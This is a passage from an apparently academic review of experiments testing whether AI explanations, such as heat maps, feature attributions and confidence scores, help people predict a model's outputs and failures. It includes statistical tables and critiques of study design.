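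Testing different people in each condition is usually safest, because people who have seen an explanation can't forget it when they are tested without one. Testing the same people with and without explanations controls for differences in individual ability, so it needs fewer participants. But if the explanations always come second, any improvement may be due to practice. A separate group that does both rounds without explanations would show how much people improve through practice alone.

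Paying people for accuracy motivates them, but it can reward the wrong strategy. At one cent per correct answer, User A earns 90 cents and User B earns 83. A bonus based on balanced accuracy, or on how harmful each type of error is, would pay B more. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people detect the rare ones, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

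Finally, the analysis should treat both the participants and the items as samples. If 40 people answer the same 50 items, the study has 2,000 answers but only 50 items. Three unusually revealing heat maps could raise everyone's score, and a calculation that treats the answers as independent would overstate the evidence that other heat maps help. One remedy is a bootstrap, which recalculates the gain many times, each time using participants and items drawn at random from those in the study, with repeats allowed. The spread of the results indicates how much the gain might vary with other people and items.

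### Hase and Bansal's tests of five methods

Hase and Bansal followed most of these principles in a study where participants predicted the outputs of neural networks on two tasks. In one, the networks classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative. In the other, they predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The main networks were right about 81% and 83% of the time, respectively.

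They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed five words or personal details with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output would very probably stay the same.
- Prototype showed a known case that the network treated as most similar. It required a network of its own, with slightly lower accuracy, because the method is built into the model.
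- Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
- Composite combined the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They earned a flat $15 an hour and had to pass a screening test on the procedure. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of ten combinations of task and method. Some returned for a second combination, and the researchers analysed 2,166 responses from 39 tests in total.

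In the forward simulation test, people studied 16 examples with the true answers and the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. Because the explained examples were never test items, the explanations could not reveal the outputs people had to predict. In the counterfactual simulation test, people predicted the network's outputs on edited inputs, first without explanations of its original outputs and then with them. They also saw the true answers for the original inputs.

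The researchers also balanced the inputs so that people could not score well just by knowing the right answers. Correct and incorrect outputs of both classes were equally common, so someone who always gave the true answer would correctly predict the system's output half the time. Half the edits in the counterfactual test changed the output. Everyone working on the same task saw the same items.

The table shows the change in accuracy after people saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both tasks.

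| | Movie reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
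| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on the income task (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Even if no method worked, we would expect about one of 20 such results to reach significance by chance, so the evidence for these two is modest. The other results don't show that the methods are useless, since most of the intervals include gains of ten points or more. Hase and Bansal also urge caution because the intervals are wide.

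One example shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The network classified a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's rule was the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and people could not infer anything from it. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses correctly predicted that the output would become negative.

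People also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings on both tasks, although Composite barely changed accuracy on the income task. The ratings also didn't predict whether people would get the corresponding counterfactual item right. A rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income. Ratings and accuracy may still be weakly related, but an experimenter could not use the ratings in place of the test.

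The design lacks a control group that repeats the test without explanations. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone, but people had also studied the examples a second time and were answering the same questions again. The effect of repetition was probably small, since several methods produced almost no improvement, but part of LIME's 11 points could come from it.

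In the study's movie-review task, predicting which of the two outputs the network will give amounts to predicting whether it will fail, because most readers can tell whether a review is positive. This isn't true of the income task, because few people can tell from a table whether a stranger earns more than $50,000. The networks were wrong on half the test inputs, compared with fewer than a fifth in ordinary use.

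### Partial credit for near misses

Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues argue in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2025) that scoring predictions only as right or wrong discards information. In their main experiment, 86 people watched an AI agent play a game similar to tic-tac-toe on a board of 36 squares, and predicted four of its moves. Each group saw none, some or all of three charts showing the scores the agent gave each square. Of the 86 people, 10 predicted the first move correctly, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. When nearly everyone is wrong or nearly everyone is right, right-or-wrong scores can show little effect from an explanation.

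For the second move, however, 61.6% of people predicted the same wrong square, which the agent had ranked among its four best. Koujalgi and colleagues propose using the agent's own scores to give such answers credit. "Loss in value" is the agent's score for its chosen move minus its score for the predicted move. "Loss in rank" is how many places below the chosen move the agent ranked the predicted one. A third measure compares the agent's ranking of the squares with a ranking based on how many people in a group predicted each square.

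The new measures revealed little more about the explanations. Right-or-wrong scoring showed no significant differences between the groups. Loss in rank showed one, on the first move, where people who saw a particular pair of charts made worse predictions than the others (p = 0.042). Their predictions averaged 15.4 places below the agent's choice, compared with 10.6 for people without explanations. A reanalysis of an earlier study, with 124 people and a game with four possible actions, found no significant differences. Koujalgi and colleagues acknowledge that very easy and very hard items remained a problem, so items must still be chosen carefully even with finer scoring.

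Their argument also applies to failure prediction. They say that asking whether a self-driving car will hit any cones in a construction zone yields too little information, and suggest asking which cone it will hit, if any. The answers would show how precisely people understand the car, and someone who named the cone next to the right one could get partial credit. But someone who predicts that the car will just miss a cone it actually clips has failed to predict the accident, even though their error about the car's path is small.

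## What an explanation of a model can reveal about its errors

An explanation computed from a model contains no information about the right answer beyond what the model already contains. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that an explanation can help people recognise a model's errors only if they already know something about the task. If so, some explanations will not help people spot errors, however accurately they describe the model.

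The argument has four premises:

- Software such as LIME produces the explanation from the model and the input alone, without using the true answers. Someone who already had the model and the input would therefore learn nothing more about the truth from the explanation.
- The model's answer is the best one it can give. It cannot answer badly while its explanation contains evidence that would have corrected the answer.
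- The person has no task knowledge, which Chen and colleagues call task-specific intuition. General abilities, such as telling the colours of a heat map apart, don't count.
- The person makes the best possible use of whatever information is available. The conclusions are therefore upper limits, and real people may fall short of them.

### The two theorems

By Theorem 1, an explanation computed from the model alone can help people predict the model's output when they cannot see it. The proof uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Without an explanation, nothing in the diagram connects a person's guess for a given input to the model's output for that input. The explanation comes from the model, so showing it to the person creates a connection. The theorem does not imply that every explanation helps.

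Theorem 2 states that when people can see the model's output, an explanation cannot improve their knowledge of the right answer, or of whether the model is wrong, beyond what the output already allows. In the proof, people who know the right answers can recognise every error by comparing them with the output, so the explanation adds nothing. For people who don't know the right answers, the diagram implies that the explanation is independent of the truth once the model and the input are fixed. The model's answer is already the best available guess, so they can do no better than accept it every time. A person and a model can therefore do better together than either alone on such a task only if the person has task knowledge.

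Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien that reads no human language and has to judge how a model sorts texts by topic. The explanation highlights the word "basketball" in a text the model has labelled "sport". The alien can learn that this string of symbols makes the model answer "sport" and use that to predict later outputs. But it doesn't know what basketball is, so it cannot tell whether the label is correct.

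Neither theorem deals directly with failure prediction, which has to be done without seeing the output. But if the alien cannot recognise errors when it has both the output and the explanation, it cannot predict them from the explanation alone, because it then has less information. Theorem 1 still allows explanations to help people who know the right answers predict failures, since they can compare the output they predict with the right answer.

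### Irrelevant evidence and evidence used in the wrong direction

Readers who know the task can use an explanation to detect possible errors in two ways. First, they can judge whether the evidence is relevant. If a model calls a hotel review fake and the explanation highlights the word "Chicago", a reader who thinks a city's name has no bearing on honesty has a reason to doubt the answer. Second, they can judge how the evidence affects the answer, which Chen and colleagues call mechanism. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend because the defendant is well educated. A reader who believes that education makes reoffending less likely would conclude that the model used relevant evidence in the wrong direction.

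These doubts are only as reliable as the reader's knowledge of the subject. In the dataset that inspired the hotel example, the word "Chicago" does help to identify fake reviews. Crowd workers wrote the fake reviews about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street. A reader who dismissed the word as irrelevant would reject correct answers. The explanation might teach the reader something new about fake reviews, but the reader would need some reason to believe the model. A model can also reach a correct answer from bad evidence. For example, a classifier that identifies wolves by the presence of snow is right about every wolf that stands on snow.

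Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud as they predicted incomes and classified biographies with a model's help. Participants overrode the model because they had a strong opinion about the answer, thought the explanation showed poor use of the evidence, or believed the model was unreliable on that type of case. The last reason requires knowledge of the model's limitations rather than of the task.

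In the same study, feature attributions did not improve people's decisions and made them more likely to follow wrong predictions. Showing two similar training examples, with the model's predictions and the true answers, helped people outperform both the model and unaided people. This doesn't conflict with Theorem 2, because true answers are not computed from the model. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes another explanation that draws on more than the model, because it also accounts for the information that people's decisions already reflect. Adding it to SHAP, a standard feature attribution method, improved joint performance more than SHAP did alone.

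### A calibrated confidence score

A confidence score offers a way to test Theorem 2. It comes from the model alone, and Chen and colleagues count it as an explanation in their review of earlier studies. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, with a confidence of 0.95 on half the items and 0.65 on the other half. The scores are calibrated, so the model is right on 95% of the first half and 65% of the second. Out of 1,000 items, it gets 200 wrong:

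| Confidence | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 475 | 25 |
| 0.65 | 325 | 175 |

Someone without task knowledge who sees only the answers can do no better than call every answer correct, for an accuracy of 80%. If this person also sees the confidence scores and calls every low-confidence answer wrong, accuracy falls to 65%. But the person catches 175 of the 200 failures (87.5%), while wrongly flagging 325 of the 800 correct answers (about 41%). The person's ability to tell failures from correct answers, measured by d′, rises from zero to about 1.4.

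This appears to contradict the theorem. Chen and colleagues define an improvement as a higher correlation between a person's judgements and the facts. The flags have a correlation of 0.375 with the model's errors, which judgements that never vary cannot track.

The proof seems to go wrong in two places. It shows that an explanation adds nothing for someone who has the whole model and the input, but a person who sees only the answer doesn't have the whole model. It also claims that accepting every answer is the best policy, which is true only if the goal is accuracy. Even a low-confidence answer is right more often than wrong, so rejecting it lowers accuracy, but rejecting it is still better if a missed failure is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a needless check.

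The best reply is that the person in the example knows more than anyone could learn from the model alone. The alien sees a score of 0.65 but cannot tell whether low scores go with more errors or fewer. People can learn that the scores are calibrated only by comparing the model's answers with the truth, so anyone who knows this already knows something about the model's errors. Chen and colleagues take a similar view when they recommend adding measured error rates to explanations, such as that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. They describe this as incorporating z, the model's errors, into the explanation.

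The reply saves the theorem but weakens it, because the necessary knowledge may be only a record of the model's past successes and failures. An alien that had watched the model fail mainly on low-confidence items would still not know what sport is, but it could predict failures better than chance. Participants in a failure-prediction test gain this kind of knowledge from practice rounds with feedback. Theorem 2 could therefore still hold even if explanations helped people who know nothing about the task predict failures.

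In practice, confidence scores may not separate right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as in the example. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) reworded language models' least confident answers to sound uncertain. Other language models then judged whether each answer was correct. Rewording every answer worked at least as well as rewording only the least confident ones. The improvement was usually below 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the study's three confidence measures contained little usable information about which answers were wrong.

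### Ideal reasoners and single cases

An explanation is useless to an alien with no knowledge of the task, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) concludes that it is also useless to a perfect reasoner with complete knowledge of the task. This reasoner has the input and the model's answer, and knows how often each combination of input, model answer and correct answer occurs. Software calculates the explanation from the input and the model's answer, so the explanation tells the reasoner nothing new.

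Real people are somewhere in between. They often have relevant knowledge but overlook part of the input or can't work out what it implies. According to Guo and Hullman's team, an explanation can help such people by making the information in the input easier to extract. For example, a heat map might lead a reader to an important phrase they had missed in a long review.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretically possible improvement over guessing. Heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but heat maps that highlighted random words also raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with which words mattered to the model. In the other experiment,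 people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations offered little information that their own decisions lacked, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

Theorems 1 and 2 also cover only one case at a time and assume that the person's mental model doesn't change. They therefore don't account for how people can learn something from one explained case, such as the husky labelled "wolf", and apply it to later cases.

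Chen and colleagues discuss such learning in an appendix and acknowledge that a better overall understanding is often the real goal. They maintain that people who don't know the right answers still need task knowledge to learn about the model's errors over time. They don't prove this separately, and the track-record example suggests that "task knowledge" would again have to include feedback on past errors. The framework also leaves out psychological biases, such as difficulty reasoning with numbers.

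### An experiment on income predictions

Chen and colleagues examined the role of task knowledge by asking 242 people, recruited online, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged eight profiles with the help of a simulated model, which gave a prediction and highlighted the feature that supposedly mattered most. The profiles listed only education and age, which always suggested opposite answers. Half described people in their twenties with a master's degree, and half described people in their late forties who had only attended middle school.

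The researchers showed 106 participants numerical scores for "feature A" and "feature B" instead of education and age, which removed most of what they could know about the task. The other 136 saw the real features and answered questions about their beliefs before starting. Of these, 70 believed both that education matters more than age and that income rises with each.

The researchers report that people agreed with the model 70.64% of the time on average with anonymous features and 54.32% with real ones, which fits the idea that people without task knowledge defer to the model. But the appendix lists the anonymous group's agreement for each of the eight types of profile, and every figure is between 39% and 49%, so the average cannot be 70.64%. If the appendix is correct, people agreed with the model less often when the features were anonymous, so this result is unreliable as it stands.

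The other results concern the 70 participants with the expected beliefs:

| Model's prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| What the education level suggests | Education | 90.71% |
| What the education level suggests | Age | 83.57% |
| What the age suggests | Age | 25.00% |
| What the age suggests | Education | 22.14% |

Comparing the first two rows is the most informative. The predictions were identical and only the highlighted feature differed, so the drop in agreement of about seven points (p = 0.017) must come from the explanation. People were somewhat less willing to accept a plausible prediction when the model seemed to have based it on the wrong evidence. As Chen and colleagues point out, the much lower agreement in the last two rows could have arisen even if everyone ignored the explanations, because those predictions contradicted what participants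 already believed.

They also state that the results "do not directly substantiate our primary theorems", though they consider the results strong supporting evidence. The theorems are about how well people can know the truth and the model's errors, but the experiment measured agreement. A participant who rejects a prediction because of the highlighted feature has used task knowledge, but the prediction may still have been correct.

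### Verifying the answer

People can also catch an error without judging how the model reached its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions made with AI advice only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In its main example, an AI tells a person that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person must solve the maze or trust the AI. If the explanation draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

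Fok and Weld compare the route to a certificate in computer science, a solution that may be very hard to find but is quick to check. The check may confirm a correct answer but fail to show that an answer is wrong. If the route crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another route may still exist. The explanation must also match the question. If the AI says which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect a drawing of the route to that exit to be little help, because the person would also need the shortest routes to the other two.

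Most feature attributions don't allow this kind of check. Highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the model, but a person still has to read the rest of the review to know whether it is positive. A model can make a mistake for a credible reason, in which case the explanation reassures people about a wrong answer. It can also reach a correct answer for a bad reason, and someone who notices the reason may reject the answer. Even someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

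Fok and Weld agree with Chen and colleagues that verification requires task knowledge. For example, a person who checks a route through a maze has to know that it can't cross walls. But the route doesn't have to be faithful to how the AI found it, so a person can verify the answer without learning anything about when the AI will fail next. In a failure-prediction test on the same maze, the route would be label leakage. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's capabilities better over time.

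Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with AI help outperformed both people alone and AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, recommendations with confidence scores produced the same outcome without explanations. However, they decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without revealing the answer. For instance, a warning that the model is unreliable can lead people to make better use of what they know.

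Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, had 48 Siemens factory workers look for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards. All the workers saw a model's quality score and a picture of a faultless board, and a randomly chosen half also saw heat maps of suspected defects. Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong predictions, while those without them overruled 86.4%. The maps raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 points, and that of people recruited online by almost as much, 6.3 points. This suggests that long experience was not essential, since anyone could compare the marked spot with the faultless board.

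Chest X-rays don't allow such a simple comparison. When 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays, those with heat maps followed more of the model's correct predictions (82.1% compared with 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% compared with 57.7%). Their balanced accuracy was still 4.7 points higher. We would expect this contrast from the verifiability argument, but the evidence is limited. The accuracy that Senoner and colleagues report for the two models implies only five wrong predictions in each set of images, so a few unusual images could explain the contrast.

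Written reasons can be hard to verify even when they set out every step. Zhu and colleagues gave 19 students a language model's answers to competition-level mathematics problems. The students judged correctly whether an answer was right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. In further tests with language models as judges, rewriting the reasoning in a simpler or more structured style did not consistently help. The judges did better when the rewritten text pointed out disagreements with other attempts at the same mathematics problem or, for factual questions, marked claims that a stronger model had checked and found doubtful.

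## Crowd-worker studies of image classifiers and question-answering systems

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people became much better at predicting a visual question answering system's failures after 50 practice trials with feedback, but none of the explanations tested produced a detectable gain. In later experiments with image models, some explanations improved people's predictions and others made them worse.

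These experiments used older systems. The system in the 2018 trials answered about 62% of questions correctly on a standard benchmark, compared with about 83% for people. Today's systems make fewer and different errors, so the results are better evidence about how people use explanations than about how predictable current systems are.

### Practice and explanations compared

Chandrasekaran and colleagues recruited 280 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some workers predicted whether the system would fail, and others predicted its exact answer. Each worker saw 100 photographs, all with the same question to make patterns easier to spot. The seven questions used in the study asked about the species of an animal, the time of day, people's activities, whether it was raining, the type of room, the number of people and the colour of an umbrella.

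Workers practiced on the first 50 photographs and took the test on the other 50. After each practice prediction, workers in the feedback groups learned whether the system had been right or, in the output-prediction task, what it had answered. Nobody received feedback during the test. Workers could take part only once, because they would have brought knowledge of the system to a second attempt.

| | Failure prediction | Output prediction |
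|---|---|---|
| Always answering "right" | 58.29% | – |
| Always giving the system's most common answer | – | 13.40% |
| Giving its most common answer to each question | – | 31.43% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback added 13.09 points to failure prediction and 29.84 points to output prediction. Workers learned, for example, that the system usually answered "no" when asked whether it was raining, and that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time. They also noticed that it was bad at counting people and seemed to guess the number from the general layout of the scene.

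Each worker had only one question, so feedback also taught them how often the system got that question right, which may explain some of the gain in failure prediction. For example, if the system was right 90% of the time about rain and 30% about the time of day, workers who learned only this could always answer "right" for rain and "wrong" for the time of day. They would average 80%, compared with 60% for always answering "right" to both. Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't report how well this strategy would have done in their test. For output prediction, they report that the equivalent strategy scores 31.43%. Workers with feedback beat it by almost 20 points, so they must have learned something about how the system's answers depended on the photograph.

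Other groups saw one of three explanations: unlabelled confidence bars, attention maps over the photograph and the question, or a Grad-CAM heat map. The researchers tried the explanations in three arrangements:

- during both practice and test, with feedback in practice
- during practice only, with feedback
- during the test only, without any feedback

In both tasks, none of these groups differed significantly from workers who had the same feedback but no explanation. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

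The groups were too small to rule out modest gains. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study from a year earlier, reports the same scores as the later version for workers with and without feedback. It had two workers per question in each group, or 14 in all, who together made 700 test predictions. Even if all 700 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two such groups would extend about 4.5 points either way. A gain of three or four points from explanations could easily have been missed, although a gain as large as the one from feedback probably would not have been.

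### What the 2017 version did differently

The 2017 version tested explanations only together with feedback, so it left open whether explanations help people who have no other way to learn about the system. The 2018 paper tested explanations without feedback and found no detectable gain either.

The 2017 version reports 415 workers and about 65,000 responses across all its experiments, some of which the later paper left out. In one of the omitted experiments, 88 workers with no experience of the system predicted its failures on 1,000 pairs of photographs and questions, drawn from a much wider range of questions. Their predictions were correct 59.88% of the time, slightly below the 61.52% they would have scored by always predicting that the system would be right. Their balanced accuracy was 54.24%, so they could tell failures from successes slightly better than chance. They were too optimistic,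 predicting a correct answer 75.46% of the time. They often expected the system to get counting questions right, although systems of that period were poor at counting.

In another experiment, 14 workers practised predicting the system's answers using montages of 4 to 16 photographs to which it had given the same answer. A montage is a kind of explanation by example, since it shows which images the system treats as similar. These workers correctly predicted 68.7% of the answers during practice, compared with 49.3% for workers who practised on single photographs. But when both groups were tested on single photographs, the montage group scored 41.6% and the other group 51.1%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that looking for what a group of images had in common kept workers from learning to interpret individual images.

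### What software could predict

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained software to predict the system's failures from different kinds of information. The table ranks these predictors alongside the workers.

| Predictor | Accuracy at predicting failures |
|---|---|
| Always answering "right" | 58.29% |
| Software using the system's confidence in its top answer | 60% |
| Software using its five highest probabilities | 61.43% |
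| Workers without feedback | 62.66% |
| Software using the question and the photograph | 65% |
| Software using the question and the Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% |
| Software using the probabilities of all 1,000 answers | 81% |

These scores partly explain why the confidence bars didn't help. The bars showed the five highest probabilities, and even software trained on those five numbers barely did better than always answering "right", so people had little to learn from them.

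The Grad-CAM result is harder to explain. Software predicted failures about eight points better from the question and the map than from the question and the photograph, so the maps contained relevant information. Workers may already have gotten much of that information from the photograph. The software also learned from about 81,000 examples, while workers had 50, and some patterns may be too subtle to learn from so few. For such reasons, the researchers warn against using the scores to compare the abilities of people and machines.

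The best predictor also received the system's probabilities for all 1,000 answers, which reveal the answer it is about to give. The workers couldn't see that answer. The software could therefore learn, for instance, that some answers are usually wrong. In the 2017 version, the researchers suggest that this predictor's score might make a good "explanation modality" for people who predict failures, which raises the question of whether any useful warning counts as an explanation.

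A recent study of medical images also found that classifiers' confidence was a better guide to errors than saliency maps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there and on X-rays from hospitals in California and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities the classifiers reported were false alarms. The researchers measured how strongly each saliency map concentrated on the chest, and tested whether this distinguished correct reports from false alarms. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) was 0.48 to 0.62 for the map measure and 0.61 to 0.69 for the classifiers' confidence. The results rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding the map measure to a predictor based on confidence.

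For one classifier, the relationship reversed. More concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany false alarms at the original hospital, but more likely to accompany correct reports in Vietnam. A doctor who had learned to read the maps at one hospital could therefore be misled at the other. However, Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to a single number, so its detailed pattern may still contain more information.

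### Maps that look right when the answer is wrong

One worker in the 2017 experiments commented that "looking at the right spot doesn't always mean she will guess correctly", where "she" is the system. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) found that this was a general problem with attention maps. In that study, which used a newer visual question answering system, workers predicted failures with 57.18% accuracy without explanations and 56.87% with attention maps.

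The workers tended to predict a correct answer when the map highlighted the part of the photograph relevant to the question. To test this strategy, Ray and colleagues compared the system's maps with records of where people looked when they answered the same questions. The average correlation was 0.32 when the system was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. A map can highlight the right part of a photograph even when the system misidentifies what is there. In one example, the system was asked what kind of truck was in a photograph, and it called a dump truck a pickup even though the map correctly highlighted the truck.

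Ray and colleagues therefore created "error maps". They trained a second network to predict when the first would fail, and used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions that made the second network expect a failure. Workers who saw error maps together with one of two improved kinds of attention map did slightly better:

| Explanation | Correct on the system's successes | Correct on its failures | Overall |
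|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.02% | 49.31% | 57.18% |
| Standard attention map | 63.16% | 49.56% | 56.87% |
| Error map and selected attention map | 59.53% | 60.42% | 60.00% |
| Error map and human-like attention map | 65.21% | 55.06% | 60.13% |

In the third row, workers caught more failures but also doubted correct answers more often, which indicates some shift in response bias. Their discrimination also improved, with d′ rising from about 0.34 to about 0.51. But the second network alone could predict failures with about 70% accuracy, so workers would have done better to follow its predictions than to interpret its maps.

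Ray and colleagues also show that such an explanation is easy to game. They made a fake attention map that highlighted the centre of the photograph when the second network expected success and random spots when it expected failure. The fake map scored 14.51 on their automatic measure of how helpful a map should be, while the best genuine map scored 4.93. Anyone who knew the trick could use the fake map to predict failures without learning anything about how the system works.

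### Two experiments in which explanations added to feedback

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations helped participants predict whether a system would answer questions correctly, even though every participant also received feedback. The 90 participants, in six groups of 15, each spent up to an hour making these predictions. After each prediction, they saw the correct answer and the system's five most probable answers. The control group never saw explanations. The other groups alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and blocks without them.

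The explanations included attention maps, outlines of important objects, diagrams of how objects were related, and short texts. One group could redraw the attention map and see how the system's answer changed. When the system was wrong, participants with explanations predicted more accurately than the control group (p < 0.0001), but the difference was not significant when it was right (p = 0.061). The group that saw every kind of explanation did no better than the others. In interviews, some of its members said there was too much information or that the explanations conflicted.

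The p-value makes this result look stronger than it is, because the test treated more than 10,000 trials from only 90 people as independent. Some of the explanations also contained information that the system didn't have. Human annotators had labelled the objects in the photographs, and the software used the system's attention to choose which labels to show. A gain from such labels doesn't show that people learned how the system works.

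Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before making their prediction. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the system was right and less accurate predictions when it was wrong, as we would expect if people took a convincing explanation as a sign that the answer would be correct.

*Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested a different kind of explanation with 149 Mechanical Turk workers. The system classified photographs as related to baseball or not, and workers predicted its answer for three blocks of 20 photographs, with feedback after each one. In the second and third blocks, workers in half the conditions also saw the four images that the classifier's internal features placed closest to the photograph. Since there were only two possible answers and workers could nearly always identify baseball themselves, predicting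 the classifier's answer amounted to predicting whether it would be wrong.

In the final block, workers who saw the neighbouring images got 14.3 of 20 predictions right on average, compared with 12.8 for the control group (p < 0.0001), an explanation gain of 7.5 percentage points. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in every block, so a worker who always expected it to be right would have done almost as well as the group with explanations. Workers in that group did better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's answer, which suggests that they treated the neighbours as votes.

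The neighbours also made workers worse at identifying the photographs themselves. The group given this explanation correctly identified 98.9% of the photographs in the first block, but only 92.4% in the second and 93.4% in the third, while the control group stayed at about 98%. An explanation can therefore help people predict the model's answer while making them worse at recognising the right one, and they need to know both answers to predict failures in this way.

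### Guessing an image classifier's wrong label

*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) reports that saliency maps made people worse at guessing which wrong label a classifier had given a photograph. The 150 Mechanical Turk workers saw the photograph and its correct label, knew that the classifier had got it wrong, and picked the classifier's label from five options. Because the classifier had mislabeled every photograph, the study doesn't measure whether people can tell when the classifier will fail.

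None of the workers received feedback. Those in the explanation condition saw five maps at once. Three showed the 20%, 40% or 50% of the photograph that was most important for the classifier's answer, with the rest blacked out. The fourth was a Grad-CAM map, and the fifth came from SmoothGrad, which averages the heat maps of many slightly altered copies of the image.

The first experiment used 100 photographs with maps and a different 100 without them, and most workers took part in both conditions. Accuracy was 0.73 with maps and 0.81 without. The second, stricter experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, and no worker could take part in both. Accuracy was 0.63 with maps and 0.73 without (p < 0.01).

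Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the probable cause of the error:

| Probable cause | Experiment 1: no maps | Experiment 1: maps | Experiment 2: no maps | Experiment 2: maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier used only part of the object | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Classifier labelled another object in the photograph | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| The two classes look alike | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
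| Classifier relied on the background or context | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

In both experiments, the losses were significant for classes that look alike and for errors due to background or context. The small gains in the first two rows were not significant. In the second experiment, 112 of the 200 photographs involved classes that look alike, and these photographs accounted for about 95% of the overall loss.

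This pattern may have more to do with the answer options than with the maps. One option was the classifier's actual answer, and the researchers drew the other four at random from almost 1,000 remaining labels. Suppose the classifier took a husky for a wolf, and the options were "wolf", "teapot", "violin", "school bus" and "volcano". A worker could choose "wolf" by looking at the dog, without knowing anything about the classifier. When the classes looked alike, workers without maps chose correctly 84–87% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

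The maps may have distracted workers from this easy strategy. Overall resemblance is harder to see when 80% of a photograph is blacked out, even if the original is next to it. Workers also earned the same five cents per photograph whether or not they had five maps to study, so some may have hurried. A harder test would use options that all resemble the photograph, such as the classifier's five most probable wrong answers. Workers would then need to know something about the classifier to choose among them.

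Because workers saw all five maps together, the experiment cannot show whether a single map would have helped. It also had no group with sham maps, which could have shown whether any extra picture would lower accuracy. There is some evidence that it might. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who practised with maps of visually striking areas, which did not depend on the classifier, were worse at predicting its answers than people who practised without maps.

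### Ranking and rating a system's abilities

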